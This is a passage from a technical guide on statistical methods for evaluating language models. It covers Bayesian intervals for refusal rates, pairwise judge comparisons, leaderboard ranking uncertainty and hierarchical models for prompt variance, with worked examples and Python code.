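The pooled interval is a good check on the Bayesian interval for the mean. It treats all the labels as tosses of one coin, even though the prompts have different refusal probabilities. If every prompt has the same number of generations, this makes the interval too wide, if anything. The total number of refusals follows a Poisson binomial distribution, and Tang and Tang recount a theorem by Wassily Hoeffding that the ordinary binomial is the most spread out of all Poisson binomial distributions with the same mean. For 1,000 refusals in 1,000 generations, the pooled interval's one-sided 95% lower limit for the refusal rate is 99.7%.

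A similar limit for the minimum is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson limit for the prompt with the fewest refusals, computed as if it were the only prompt. If every prompt gets ten refusals in ten, this limit is 74%, whether the benchmark has 100 prompts or 10,000. The limit is wrong only if the prompt with the lowest true refusal probability is below 74% and still produces ten refusals in ten, which happens less than 5% of the time. Independent Jeffreys priors instead give a limit of roughly 55% for 100 prompts, and that limit keeps falling as the benchmark grows.

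The lowest observed refusal rate is a poor estimate of the true minimum, though. When the leaky model answers each prompt 50 times, there is an 83% chance that at least one prompt shows a refusal rate of 92% or less, even though the model's true minimum is 98%. A tester who wants to report the worst prompt should generate new answers to that prompt and estimate its refusal probability from those alone.

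## Compare two models on the same prompts

A judge can read one answer from each of two models and pick the better one, or label each model's answers separately so that the tester can subtract one refusal rate from the other. The two methods can rank the models differently. If model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and model B refuses 95%, a judge may still prefer B's answers on most prompts because B explains its refusals more politely. The methods also need different calculations, because a preference label describes a pair of answers and a refusal label describes a single answer.

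### Define the win probability

With $b(y, y')$ as the judge's label for a pair of outputs, $y$ from A and $y'$ from B, the win probability on prompt $m$ is

$$\theta_m = \sum_{y,\,y'} b(y, y')\, p_A(y \mid x_m)\, p_B(y' \mid x_m)$$

The tester estimates the pairwise preference rate by drawing one output from each model, asking the judge to compare them, and repeating with new outputs. Fifty comparisons require 50 outputs from each model.

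Comparing every A output with every B output gives 2,500 labels from those 100 outputs, but the labels are not independent. Suppose half of A's outputs beat everything B writes and the other half lose to everything. The 2,500 labels then depend only on which 50 outputs A happened to produce, so they contain no more information than 50 labels. The observed win rate has a standard deviation of 7 points, but treating the labels as independent would give 1 point. Comparing 50 A outputs with a single stored answer from B causes a different problem, because it measures only how often A beats that answer, which may be unusually good or bad.

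The order of the two answers also matters, because a judge may favor whichever answer comes first. Suppose the judge picks the first answer regardless of content in 80% of pairs, A's answer regardless of position in 10%, and B's answer regardless of position in the remaining 10%.

| Procedure | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer always first | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Random order | 50% | 0% | 50% |
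| Both orders, with disagreement counted as a tie | 10% | 80% | 10% |

With a fixed order, A looks far better than B, and more generations would only make the tester more confident in that wrong conclusion. Randomizing the order removes the bias from the average, but the judge still appears to have a real preference on every pair. Judging each pair in both orders shows that it usually has none. This doubles the number of judge calls but requires no new outputs from the models. The two verdicts on a pair still count as one observation because they concern the same two answers.

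### Count ties as a third outcome

The win probability defined above counts a tie the same as a win for B. Suppose that in 50 comparisons on one prompt, A wins 20, B wins 15 and 15 are ties. With a uniform prior, the posterior for A's win probability is Beta(21, 31), which gives a 92% probability that it is below 50%. A reader could easily conclude that the judge prefers B, although A won more often. B's win rate, calculated the same way, is only 30%, so each model appears to lose to the other.

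The Dirichlet distribution, used earlier for refusals with a "partial" label, avoids this by giving each outcome its own probability. With $w$ wins for A, $t$ ties and $l$ wins for B, the posterior under a uniform prior is Dirichlet$(1+w,\ 1+t,\ 1+l)$. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities that A wins and that B wins. A's share of the comparisons that have a winner then follows a Beta distribution:

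$$\frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B} \sim \text{Beta}(1+w,\ 1+l)$$

This distribution does not depend on the number of ties. In the example, it is Beta(21, 16), which gives an 80% probability that the judge prefers A more often than B. This is consistent with the earlier 92%, because A probably wins more comparisons than B but less than half of the total.

The report should still include the tie rate, because a lead among decided comparisons would mean little if only 5% of comparisons had a winner. A's lead over all comparisons, $p_A - p_B$, takes ties into account. Here its posterior mean is 9 points, with a 95% interval from about −13 to 32 points. The lead is also safer to average over a benchmark than $p_A$ alone. The three-outcome prior pulls $p_A$ toward a third, so with 50 comparisons per prompt, an average win rate of 52% would become 50.9%. The prior pulls $p_B$ toward a third too, so it only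 scales the lead by 50/53.

A tester can also count the prompts on which A wins more than 75% of the time and, separately, those on which B does. This is possible because the posterior for any single outcome, or any group of outcomes, is again a Beta distribution, as Longjohn and colleagues note in an appendix to the extended version of their paper.

### GPT-4o mini against GPT-4.1 nano on MT-Bench

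Longjohn and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini (model A) and GPT-4.1 nano (model B), on the first question in each of MT-Bench's 80 conversations. They sampled 50 answers per question from each model, with the same settings as in their JailbreakBench test. GPT-4.1 mini, also from OpenAI, judged each pair of answers at temperature 0. The researchers used the binary label and uniform priors.

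With greedy decoding, the judge preferred A on 41 of the 80 prompts. With sampling, the interval for the average win probability was 51% to 53%, which is narrow because it describes only these 80 prompts. Both results suggest that the models are about equally good. But A's win probability was above 75% on about 23 prompts, and Longjohn and colleagues report that the judge preferred B just as strongly on about 20 others. They conclude that the models are not tied, because each is reliably better on different prompts.

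An average win probability near 50% can come from very different patterns. Suppose the judge prefers A 95% of the time on 40 prompts and 5% of the time on the other 40. The average is 50%, the same as if every comparison were a coin toss. If every comparison were a coin toss, it would make no difference which model a user picked, but in this example a user who picks the right model for each prompt gets the preferred answer 95% of the time.

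A split as large as the reported one is unlikely to be due to chance. If every comparison were a coin toss, there would be about a 1% chance that A won 38 or more of its 50 comparisons on at least one of the 80 prompts.

Longjohn and colleagues also present the drop from 41 prompts to 23 as evidence that a single run overstates reliability. The drop is weak evidence because the two numbers measure different things, as do 98 and 94 on JailbreakBench.

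The claim about B is weaker than the claim about A because ties count against A. When A's win probability is above 75%, the judge preferred A that often, but a low win probability for A is harder to interpret. If A wins 10% of the comparisons on a prompt, B may have won 90%, or B may have won 30% and tied 60%. Unless ties were rare or Longjohn and colleagues counted them separately, some of the 20 prompts attributed to B may be ones on which most comparisons were ties.

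The tie rule could also partly explain the even average. If 10% of all comparisons were ties, A's 52% would leave only 38% for B, and A would be well ahead.

Presentation order is the other weak point. The judge sees A's answer before B's and is instructed not to let the order influence its decision. Longjohn and colleagues don't describe swapping the answers. A bias toward the first answer would inflate A's count of 23 prompts, and a bias toward the second would inflate B's count of 20. A bias in one direction can't by itself produce strong preferences in both directions, but a bias toward A on some prompts combined with many ties on others could.

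The two models probably have different strengths, since one would expect separately trained models to differ somewhat from prompt to prompt. But the figures of 23 and 20 should be checked before anyone relies on them. This would take little work, because the judge could compare the stored answers again in the opposite order, with ties counted separately.

### Build the posterior of a difference in refusal rates

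To compare refusal rates, the tester gives each model its own posterior for every prompt. The quantity of interest is $D = W_A - W_B$, where $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the two models' refusal rates on the benchmark. The two models generate their outputs independently, so the variance of $D$ is the sum of the two variances. The simplest way to get the whole distribution is to draw a refusal probability for each prompt and model, average the draws for each model, subtract, and repeat:

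```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)

n = 10                                  # generations per prompt
r_A = np.array([10] * 92 + [6] * 8)     # refusals by model A
r_B = np.array([10] * 92 + [3] * 8)     # refusals by model B

def rate(r):                            # Jeffreys priors
    return rng.beta(0.5 + r, 0.5 + n - r, (10_000, len(r))).mean(axis=1)

diff = rate(r_A) - rate(r_B)
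low, high = np.percentile(diff, [2.5, 97.5])
p_higher = (diff > 0).mean()
```

In this example, both models refuse 92 of the 100 prompts every time. On each of the other eight, A refuses six times in ten and B three times in ten.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed refusal rate | 96.8% | 94.4% |
| 95% interval for the refusal rate | 91.2% to 93.9% | 89.0% to 91.7% |

The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 4.1 points, and the probability that A's refusal rate is higher is 98.7%.

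The priors again pull both intervals below the observed rates, but most of this error cancels in the difference. When both models get the same priors and the same number of generations per prompt, the posterior mean of the difference is

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{n}{a+b+n}\,(\bar p_A - \bar p_B)$$

where $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ are the observed rates. The priors shrink the observed gap of 2.4 points to 2.2 and cannot reverse its sign. They do make the interval wider. About two thirds of the variance of $D$ comes from the 92 prompts on which neither model ever complied.

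The cancellation fails if the models get different numbers of generations, and this can even reverse their ranking, as in the earlier example of 95% against 94%. The same can happen when a tester chooses generations adaptively and separately for each model. Longjohn and colleagues avoid this with a rule that samples both models on the same prompt each time.

The difference in averages can hide opposite results on individual prompts, just as the average win probability can. The draws for a single prompt give the probability that A refuses it more often than B. For one of the eight difficult prompts in the example, that probability is about 92%, which is much less certain than the 98.7% for the averages because it is based on only ten generations per model.

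### Overlapping intervals do not show that two models are equal

In the example, the interval for the difference between the two models excludes zero, and the probability that A's rate is higher is nearly 99%. The models' separate intervals overlap between 91.2% and 91.7%, so a reader who saw only those intervals might conclude that the test showed no clear difference.

The 95% intervals for two models' refusal rates can overlap even when the difference between the rates is clear, because independent errors partly cancel. For the two rates to be equal, A's would have to be near the bottom of its interval while B's was near the top of its own, and both are unlikely to happen together. Suppose each estimate has a standard deviation of $s$. Each interval extends $1.96s$ to either side, so the two overlap until the estimates are $3.92s$ apart. The difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$,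 so its 95% interval excludes zero once the estimates are $2.77s$ apart. If the gap is between $2.77s$ and $3.92s$, the models' intervals overlap but the interval for the difference excludes zero.

Two models may still differ when the interval for their difference includes zero. An interval from −2 to 18 points is compatible with both no difference and a very large one. To support a claim that two models are about equal, the tester has to decide how small a difference would be unimportant and then calculate the probability that the true difference is smaller than that. In the example, A almost certainly refuses more often, but the probability that the two rates are within two points of each other is about 43%, so its advantage may be too small to matter.

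Differences between refusal rates near 100% can also look smaller than they are. If one model refuses 99.9% of the time and another 99%, the gap is only 0.9 points, but the second model complies ten times as often. The odds ratio, which divides one model's odds of refusal by the other's, shows this better. Here it is 999/99, or about 10. An interval for this ratio is as easy to compute from the draws of the two refusal rates as an interval for the difference.

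### When to pair the results

So far, the comparison has covered only these 100 prompts. With the prompts fixed, the random variation in A's outputs is independent of the variation in B's, so pairing the results by prompt doesn't reduce the uncertainty. Pairing helps when the prompts are a sample from a larger pool and the tester wants to know which model would refuse more often across that pool. A sample that happens to contain many easy prompts raises both models' scores, and comparing the models prompt by prompt removes much of this shared variation.

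For example, suppose each model answers 100 prompts once. A refuses 88 and B refuses 80.

| | B refuses | B complies |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | 77 | 11 |
| A complies | 3 | 9 |

An unpaired analysis uses only the totals. With uniform priors, it gives a 94% probability that A's refusal rate is higher and a 95% interval for the difference of −2 to 18 points. A paired analysis uses all four counts. With a uniform Dirichlet prior on the four cells, the probability that A's rate is higher depends only on the 14 prompts where the models disagreed, just as ties dropped out of the preference comparison. This probability is 98%, the chance that a Beta(12, 4) variable exceeds 0.5. The 95% interval for the difference narrows to 0.3 to 15 points.

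Bowyer and colleagues tested both kinds of comparison with the same simulation design as for a single model. In the unpaired version, they generated the two models' labels independently. When there were few questions, the textbook interval for the difference had coverage far below its stated level. The Bayesian intervals for the difference and for the odds ratio had close to their stated coverage at every sample size.

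The usual alternative for an odds ratio is an interval based on Fisher's exact test. This interval guarantees coverage but is too wide. It was infinitely wide in 43.5% of the data sets with three questions, and still in 1.9% of those with 100. To explain the excess width, Bowyer and colleagues cite Patricia Altham's 1969 result that Fisher's test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis whose priors assume that one model is perfect and the other always fails.

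To produce labels that tend to agree between models, the paired simulation drew two correlated normal random numbers for each question, one per model, and counted a success for a model when its number was positive. The averages of these numbers set each model's true score. The correlation varied from one data set to the next and was usually positive, since a question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for another.

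The paired Bayesian method drew 10,000 combinations of two scores and a correlation from the prior and weighted each by how well it predicted the four counts. For small samples, all the non-Bayesian methods had coverage well below the stated level. The paired Bayesian intervals did best, and they generally still did better than the unpaired ones when the true scores did not come from the prior. When the two models' true scores were equal, however, the paired textbook interval had about the same coverage as the Bayesian one.

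Bowyer and colleagues recommend the paired Bayesian method and call the unpaired version a reasonable and simpler alternative. That seems right when the two models' results are positively correlated across prompts, because ignoring the pairing then mostly makes the interval wider than necessary. If the models tend to fail on different prompts, the correlation is negative and the unpaired interval is too narrow. A tester who has the results for each prompt can check the correlation from the table of four counts. Someone who has only the two published averages has to use the unpaired method.

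### Rank many models with Bradley-Terry ratings

Comparing every pair of models separately becomes unwieldy with dozens of models. Public preference leaderboards therefore often use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a single strength $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

How often one model beats another depends only on the difference in their strengths. A difference of 0.4 corresponds to the stronger model winning 60% of the time. If A is 0.4 stronger than B, and B is 0.4 stronger than C, then A should beat C 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two. This lets a leaderboard rank many models from comparisons of only some pairs.

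The Bradley-Terry model gives each language model a single strength, so it cannot represent strengths that vary by prompt. Suppose a benchmark has three equally common kinds of prompt. The judge ranks the models A, B, C on one kind, B, C, A on another and C, A, B on the third. A then beats B on two thirds of the prompts, B beats C on two thirds, and C beats A on two thirds. Bradley-Terry gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. It would also rate the two models in the MT-Bench study as nearly equal, regardless of which prompts each one won. The basic version cannot represent ties either.

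*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) lets each model's strength depend on features of the prompt. It uses about 140,000 human comparisons, excluding ties, from Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. It ranks ten models separately for each of ten prompt tags, such as "code" or "creative writing".

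The rankings changed a lot between tags. Qwen-Max came first for code, with a 95% interval from rank 1 to rank 4, but last for prompts tagged "specificity", with an interval from 6 to 10. Grok-4 came first for specificity, with an interval containing only rank 1, and ninth for problem solving. Most intervals were much wider than Grok-4's for specificity. For problem solving, the top-ranked model's interval ran from 1 to 8, so the data barely constrain its position. Each result describes a hypothetical prompt with exactly one tag, while a real prompt can have several. With 100 95% intervals, about five could miss the true rank, so a single striking result such as Grok-4's deserves some caution.

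Avelar Menendez and colleagues build these intervals from differences between models, because separate intervals for each model's strength can give misleading ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models clearly stronger than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number clearly weaker. If there are ten models, and two are clearly stronger than a given model and five are clearly weaker, that model's rank is between 3 and 5.

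According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), Arena's approximate ranking places a model below only those rivals whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Two models with overlapping intervals can therefore share a rank even when the data clearly favor one of them, so a shared rank is weak evidence that they are equally good.

Rankings based on these intervals can still be fragile. The same paper found that removing 29 of 57,477 human comparisons, or 0.05%, was enough to change the top of the ranking. The method selects the most influential comparisons, so removing 29 at random would rarely have the same effect. But the result shows that the leading models were so close that a few unusual votes could decide which one came first.

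Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) note in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that intervals are still less common for ranks than for scores. The usual shortcut, resampling the data, can fail when models are equally good. Two models tied for first place share ranks 1 and 2, so a correct interval has to include both, but resampled data tend to favor whichever model happened to do better in the original sample. In simulations from *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), intervals from resampling contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when there were ties. Intervals based on pairwise tests, adjusted for the number of comparisons, did so 98% of the time.

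A leaderboard with many categories may have few comparisons in each. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) deals with this by assuming that a few underlying factors explain how the models' strengths vary between tasks, so results on one task help estimate strengths on another. It then sorts models into those certainly among the best few for a task, those certainly not among them, and those the data can't place in either group. A ranking for one category is still an average over its prompts, so to find out whether one model consistently wins on a particular prompt, a tester has to generate several answers to that prompt from each model.

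## Extend the result beyond the benchmark's own prompts

The interval of 51% to 53% for the average win probability on MT-Bench applies only to the benchmark's 80 questions. Most readers want to know which model is better at questions like these. Another 80 questions of the same kind could easily move the average by several points, and generating more responses to the original 80 would not reveal that variation.

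*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy.

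Sometimes it is enough to make a claim about only the benchmark's own prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with public questions, where the aim is to know the answers to those questions. Similarly, a developer who reruns a fixed list of past failures after each update is interested in those particular prompts. But the claim that a model "refuses 98% of harmful requests" is about harmful requests in general, so it needs a wider interval.

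### Split the variance into two parts

Suppose the $M$ prompts are a random sample from a large population whose refusal probabilities have mean $\mu$ and variance $V$. The tester generates $n$ responses per prompt and averages all the labels. By the law of total variance, the variance of this average is the variance of its conditional mean plus the mean of its conditional variance, where both are conditional on the sampled prompts.

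For one randomly chosen prompt, the observed refusal rate has conditional mean $\theta$ and conditional variance $\theta(1-\theta)/n$. Its total variance is therefore $V + \mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]/n$. Averaging over $M$ independent prompts divides this by $M$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{V}{M} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]}{nM}$$

The first term is between-prompt uncertainty and the second is within-prompt uncertainty. The first term disappears when the claim is only about the fixed prompts. It stays when the claim covers new prompts, and more generations don't reduce it because $n$ appears only in the second term.

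To apply this to MT-Bench, we need to know how much the win probability varies between prompts. The Irvine group did not publish this, so we assume a standard deviation of 0.33. That would fit their results if the win probability were 95% on the 23 prompts where model A was strongly preferred, 5% on the 20 where model B was, and 50% on the other 37. With a mean of 52%, $V$ is 0.109 and the average of $\theta(1-\theta)$ is 0.141. The table gives the resulting 95% margins for 80 prompts.

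| Generations per prompt | These 80 prompts | New prompts of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.2 points | ±10.9 points |
| 5 | ±3.7 | ±8.1 |
| 10 | ±2.6 | ±7.7 |
| 50 | ±1.2 | ±7.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±7.2 |

With 50 generations per prompt, the average win probability is 52% give or take about 1 point for these questions, and 52% give or take about 7 points for questions of this kind. The wider interval, 45% to 59%, includes 50%, so either model could be better in general.

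In the top row, $V$ and $\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]$ always sum to $\mu(1-\mu)$. A single-run score therefore has variance $\mu(1-\mu)/M$ for new prompts, however the variance divides between the two terms. The leaky and patchy models from earlier both have a standard deviation of 1.4 points on a fresh sample of 100 prompts, although the patchy model's score never varies on the original prompts. This is why NIST found that the usual standard error of a simple average is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy.

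### Estimate the spread between prompts

The spread of the observed rates overstates the spread of the true probabilities. If the leaky model answers each prompt twice, its observed rates are 0%, 50% or 100%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points, even though the true probability is 98% on every prompt. To correct for this, the tester subtracts the part due to repeated sampling:

$$\hat V = S^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\hat p_m(1-\hat p_m)}{n-1}$$

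where $\hat p_m$ is the observed rate on prompt $m$ and $S^2$ is the variance of these rates across prompts. The division by $n-1$ means that the formula needs at least two generations per prompt. Wang shows how much the correction matters when comparing two models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. With five answers per question and no correction, the estimated between-prompt variance of the difference was off by about 70%, and adding questions did not help.

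A tester who only wants a margin for new prompts can skip this step. The standard error $S/\sqrt{M}$ already includes both sources of variation, because both affect the observed rates. However, it fails when every prompt gives the same result, for the same reason the Wald interval does.

### Which part is larger in practice

Wang measured both parts for more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of answers to individual questions. Wang calls the within-prompt part "prediction noise" and the between-prompt part "data noise". The main results are for paired comparisons, so the between-prompt part is the variance of $\theta_A - \theta_B$ across questions, which is small when the same questions are hard for both models.

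At temperatures from 0.7 to 1, the within-prompt part was usually the larger one. On MATH500, the between-prompt standard error was typically less than half the within-prompt one. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on 500 software tasks, it was about a sixth. Averaging several answers per question can therefore make a comparison much more sensitive. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates the smallest difference between two typical models that would be statistically significant:

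| Method | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 2 to 4 points |

The total paired variance was more predictable than either of its parts. For most benchmarks, it was close to $p(1-p)$ per question, where $p$ is the accuracy of either model. Wang explains this by assuming that the probability of a correct answer follows a Beta$(p, 1-p)$ distribution across questions. Under that distribution, half of a single model's variance lies between questions and half within them. If two models have identical probabilities on every question, the between-question halves cancel in the difference and the within-question halves add up to $p(1-p)$.

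The split between within-prompt and between-prompt variance depends on the sampling settings, though. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the within-prompt part was larger at temperature 0.8 and the between-prompt part was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Lower temperatures make each answer more predictable, which moves variance from within prompts to between them.

All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and refusals may behave differently. Larsen's results allow a rough check. With partial answers counted as compliance, an average of 96.8% of a prompt's 20 labels agreed with the majority, so the average within-prompt variance is at most about 0.034. The four models refused between 78.5% and 92.5% of the time, so the variance of a single label averages about 0.139. The remaining variance, at least 0.105, must come from differences between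 prompts, and it corresponds to a standard deviation of at least 0.32.

For these models, at least three quarters of the variance in a single refusal label lies between prompts. With 100 such prompts, the margin of error for new prompts is about 7.3 points with one generation per prompt, and it would be at least 6.3 points even with unlimited generations. This doesn't contradict Wang, because it concerns one model's refusal rate and not a difference between two. In a difference, most of the between-prompt variance could cancel if both models fail on the same prompts, but not if they fail on different ones, which I expect to happen fairly often when developers have trained their models on different refusal policies.

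### Learn the prior from the benchmark

A hierarchical model learns each prompt's prior from the benchmark, so it avoids the build-up of small errors from fixed priors. Bowyer and colleagues use a version for questions that come in groups. It works equally well for repeated generations, with each prompt as a group and its generations as the members. The model has three levels:

$$\mu \sim \text{Beta}(1,1), \qquad \kappa \sim \text{Gamma}(1,1)$$
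$$\theta_m \sim \text{Beta}(\kappa\mu,\ \kappa(1-\mu))$$
$$r_m \sim \text{Binomial}(n_m, \theta_m)$$

The top level describes the population of prompts. Its mean refusal probability is $\mu$, and the variance between prompts is $\mu(1-\mu)/(\kappa+1)$, so a larger $\kappa$ means that prompts have more similar refusal probabilities. The middle level draws a refusal probability for each prompt from this population, and the bottom level produces the counts that the tester sees.

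If $\mu$ and $\kappa$ were known, the update for each prompt would be the same as before, with $\kappa$ pretend observations of which a share $\mu$ are refusals. The posterior mean is

$$\frac{\kappa\mu + r_m}{\kappa + n_m}$$

This is a weighted average of the group mean and the prompt's own observed rate, with weight $n_m/(\kappa+n_m)$ on the observed rate. Statisticians call the pull toward the group mean shrinkage or partial pooling. If the group mean is 95% and $\kappa$ is 20, the standard deviation between prompts is about 5 points.

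| Refusals | Observed rate | Estimate with a uniform prior | Hierarchical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 60% | 91% |
| 33 of 50 | 66% | 65% | 74% |
| 0 of 3 | 0% | 20% | 83% |

Two refusals in three are weak evidence that a prompt is unusual, so the estimate stays near the group's 95%. With 33 refusals in 50, the observed rate is almost the same, but the estimate falls to 74% because the prompt's own data carry more weight.

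In a real analysis, the tester has to estimate $\mu$ and $\kappa$ too. The code below does this by weighting draws from the priors, as Bowyer and colleagues did in their paired comparison. The data are from the patchy model, with ten generations per prompt.

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import betabinom
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)

n = 10                                  # generations per prompt
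r = np.array([10] * 98 + [0] * 2)       # refusals per prompt

mu = rng.beta(1, 1, 1_000_000)
kappa = rng.gamma(1, 1, 1_000_000)
a, b = kappa * mu, kappa * (1 - mu)

logw = np.zeros(len(mu))
for value, times in zip(*np.unique(r, return_counts=True)):
    logw += times * betabinom.logpmf(value, n, a, b)
w = np.exp(logw - logw.max())
keep = rng.choice(len(w), 10_000, p=w / w.sum())

theta = rng.beta(a[keep, None] + r, b[keep, None] + n - r)
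these_prompts = theta.mean(axis=1)      # refusal rate of the benchmark
new_prompts = mu[keep]                  # mean of the population
```

The 95% interval for these 100 prompts is roughly 97.9% to 98.1%. With independent uniform or Jeffreys priors, the intervals for the same data lay entirely below the true value of 98%. The hierarchical model avoids this because it learns $\mu$ from the data, and pulling each prompt's estimate toward a mean near 98% barely changes an average of 98%.

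The same fit gives an interval of about 94% to 99.5% for the population mean. This is much wider because each prompt's ten labels were identical, so the 1,000 labels from 100 prompts count as little more than 100 observations when generalising to new prompts.

### What shrinkage can hide

In the last row of the shrinkage table, the model complied with a harmful request all three times, yet the hierarchical estimate of its refusal rate for that request is 83%. This should worry a safety tester. If the true refusal probability is zero, the estimate is badly wrong, and even 50 compliant answers in a row would only lower it to 27%.

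A complete analysis would usually do better than this, since an extreme prompt also lowers the estimate of $\kappa$ and so weakens the pull. But three compliant answers out of three would not lower it much. In a group with these values of $\mu$ and $\kappa$, there is about a 6% chance that at least one of 100 prompts would produce them by chance. The Beta distribution also contributes to the problem because it cannot represent a tight cluster of prompts with refusal rates near 95% together with a few near zero, a plausible pattern for a model with a specific gap in its training. A mixture of two groups could, but it would have more quantities to estimate.

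I would therefore use the hierarchical model to estimate averages and the raw counts to find dangerous prompts. I would also sample more generations for any prompt whose estimate is far above its observed rate.

The model also requires at least two generations per prompt, since one label per prompt gives no information about how much refusal rates vary between prompts. Several are better when refusals are nearly universal, because prompts that always give the same label contain little information about how the rest differ. The prior on $\kappa$ then matters. Gamma(1, 1) puts only a 5% probability on values above 3, which amounts to assuming that prompts probably differ a lot. A tester who thinks the prompts may be nearly alike should use a broader prior and check whether the answer changes.

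### Near-duplicates and groups of related prompts

The variance formula assumes that the prompts are independent draws, but benchmarks often include several versions of one request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If prompts come in groups of $s$ and the refusal probabilities within a group have correlation $\rho$, the between-prompt term grows by a factor of $1+(s-1)\rho$. With 100 prompts in 20 groups of five and a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 4.2, which makes this term as large as it would be with about 24 independent prompts. A claim about the fixed list doesn't need this correction, because there a duplicate counts as two prompts.

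Removing near-copies is an easy first step. Larsen compared the text of prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench and dropped any that were at least 90% similar to an earlier one. A text comparison catches small edits but misses prompts that make the same request in different words.

The model can include known groups of questions. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions using the three-level model above, with each group's true accuracy scattered around an overall mean, and then tried to recover that mean. The textbook interval and Evan Miller's version, which adjusts for related questions, both had poor coverage on small data sets. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals, which ignore groups, also had poor coverage. Only the Bayesian interval from the grouped model had the right coverage at every sample size. It had an advantage because the same model and priors had generated the data,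 so the result shows how the method performs when its assumptions hold.

Often nobody has labeled the groups. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) find them with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. They checked 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks, including three parts of HarmBench, and found some clustering in all 15. Their method treats the number of clusters as unknown, gives all prompts in a cluster the same probability, and averages the clusters with equal weight.

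They tested it on four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a security-testing tool, with 25 samples from each of two small open models. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At those rates, 100 prompts would be equivalent to between 18 and 77 independent ones. The clustered model also reduced the average error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%.

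In one of the four sets, the correction changed the comparison between the models. The plain averages put their attack success rates at 31% and 21%, but with embedding clusters the estimates were 26% and 24%. The estimates differ partly because they measure different averages. Weighting each cluster equally gives an average over topics, so a topic with many rewordings doesn't dominate as it can when each prompt has equal weight.

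Their intervals do not account for topics outside the benchmark, however. For the first model, the clustered interval ran from 24% to 28%, while the textbook one ran from 22% to 40%. Clustering leaves fewer independent samples, so an interval meant to generalise should be wider. The clustered interval was narrower because the method averages the probabilities of the clusters it found and adds no uncertainty for clusters that a different benchmark might have contained. The method also assumes one probability per cluster, which is risky for refusals because many attacks rely on changing the wording. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption in future work.

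### Several levels at once

UK AISI's HiBayES framework models generations within prompts, prompts within topics and topics within broader domains. It works with log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, and typically gives each level a normal distribution instead of the Beta. This makes it easy to add other influences, such as how much reasoning effort the model used. The posterior has no simple formula, so the software approximates it by simulation, and the tester has to check that the simulation has converged.

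In UK AISI's first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with accuracies of about 47% and 84%. Pooling all the questions gives 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall accuracy midway between the two domain accuracies, with an interval wide enough to span both. The wide interval is a sensible warning that overall accuracy depends on the mix of domains. But two domains provide very little information about accuracy in a third, so the width of such an interval depends heavily on the prior.

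UK AISI also argues that conventional standard errors are misleadingly narrow, because they were much narrower than the hierarchical model's intervals for each domain. Most of that difference comes from comparing one standard error with a 95% interval. An ordinary 95% interval for the coding questions runs from 44% to 50%, and the hierarchical one runs from 44% to 49%. Pooling changes little here because each domain has over a thousand questions. It helps most when each group has only a few observations.

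*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* tests that situation more directly. It compares four methods, including HiBayES models and a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. On a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's.

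Resampling is still a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't want to specify priors. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes drawing scenarios at random with replacement, then drawing attempts within each scenario. It warns that resampling only the attempts greatly understates the uncertainty, which is the same mistake as reporting the ±1-point margin for new prompts. Any bootstrap is also unreliable for refusal rates near 100%. If every label is a refusal, every resample contains only refusals, and the interval has zero width.

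### A hand-picked benchmark stays hand-picked

All these methods assume that the benchmark's prompts, or at least its groups of prompts, are a random sample of the prompts the tester cares about. This is almost never true of safety benchmarks, because researchers write or select the prompts to cover a list of harms, to be clear enough to judge, or to be difficult. "New prompts of this kind" then means prompts that the same people would have chosen by the same process, and no statistical model can turn these into a sample of what users ask.

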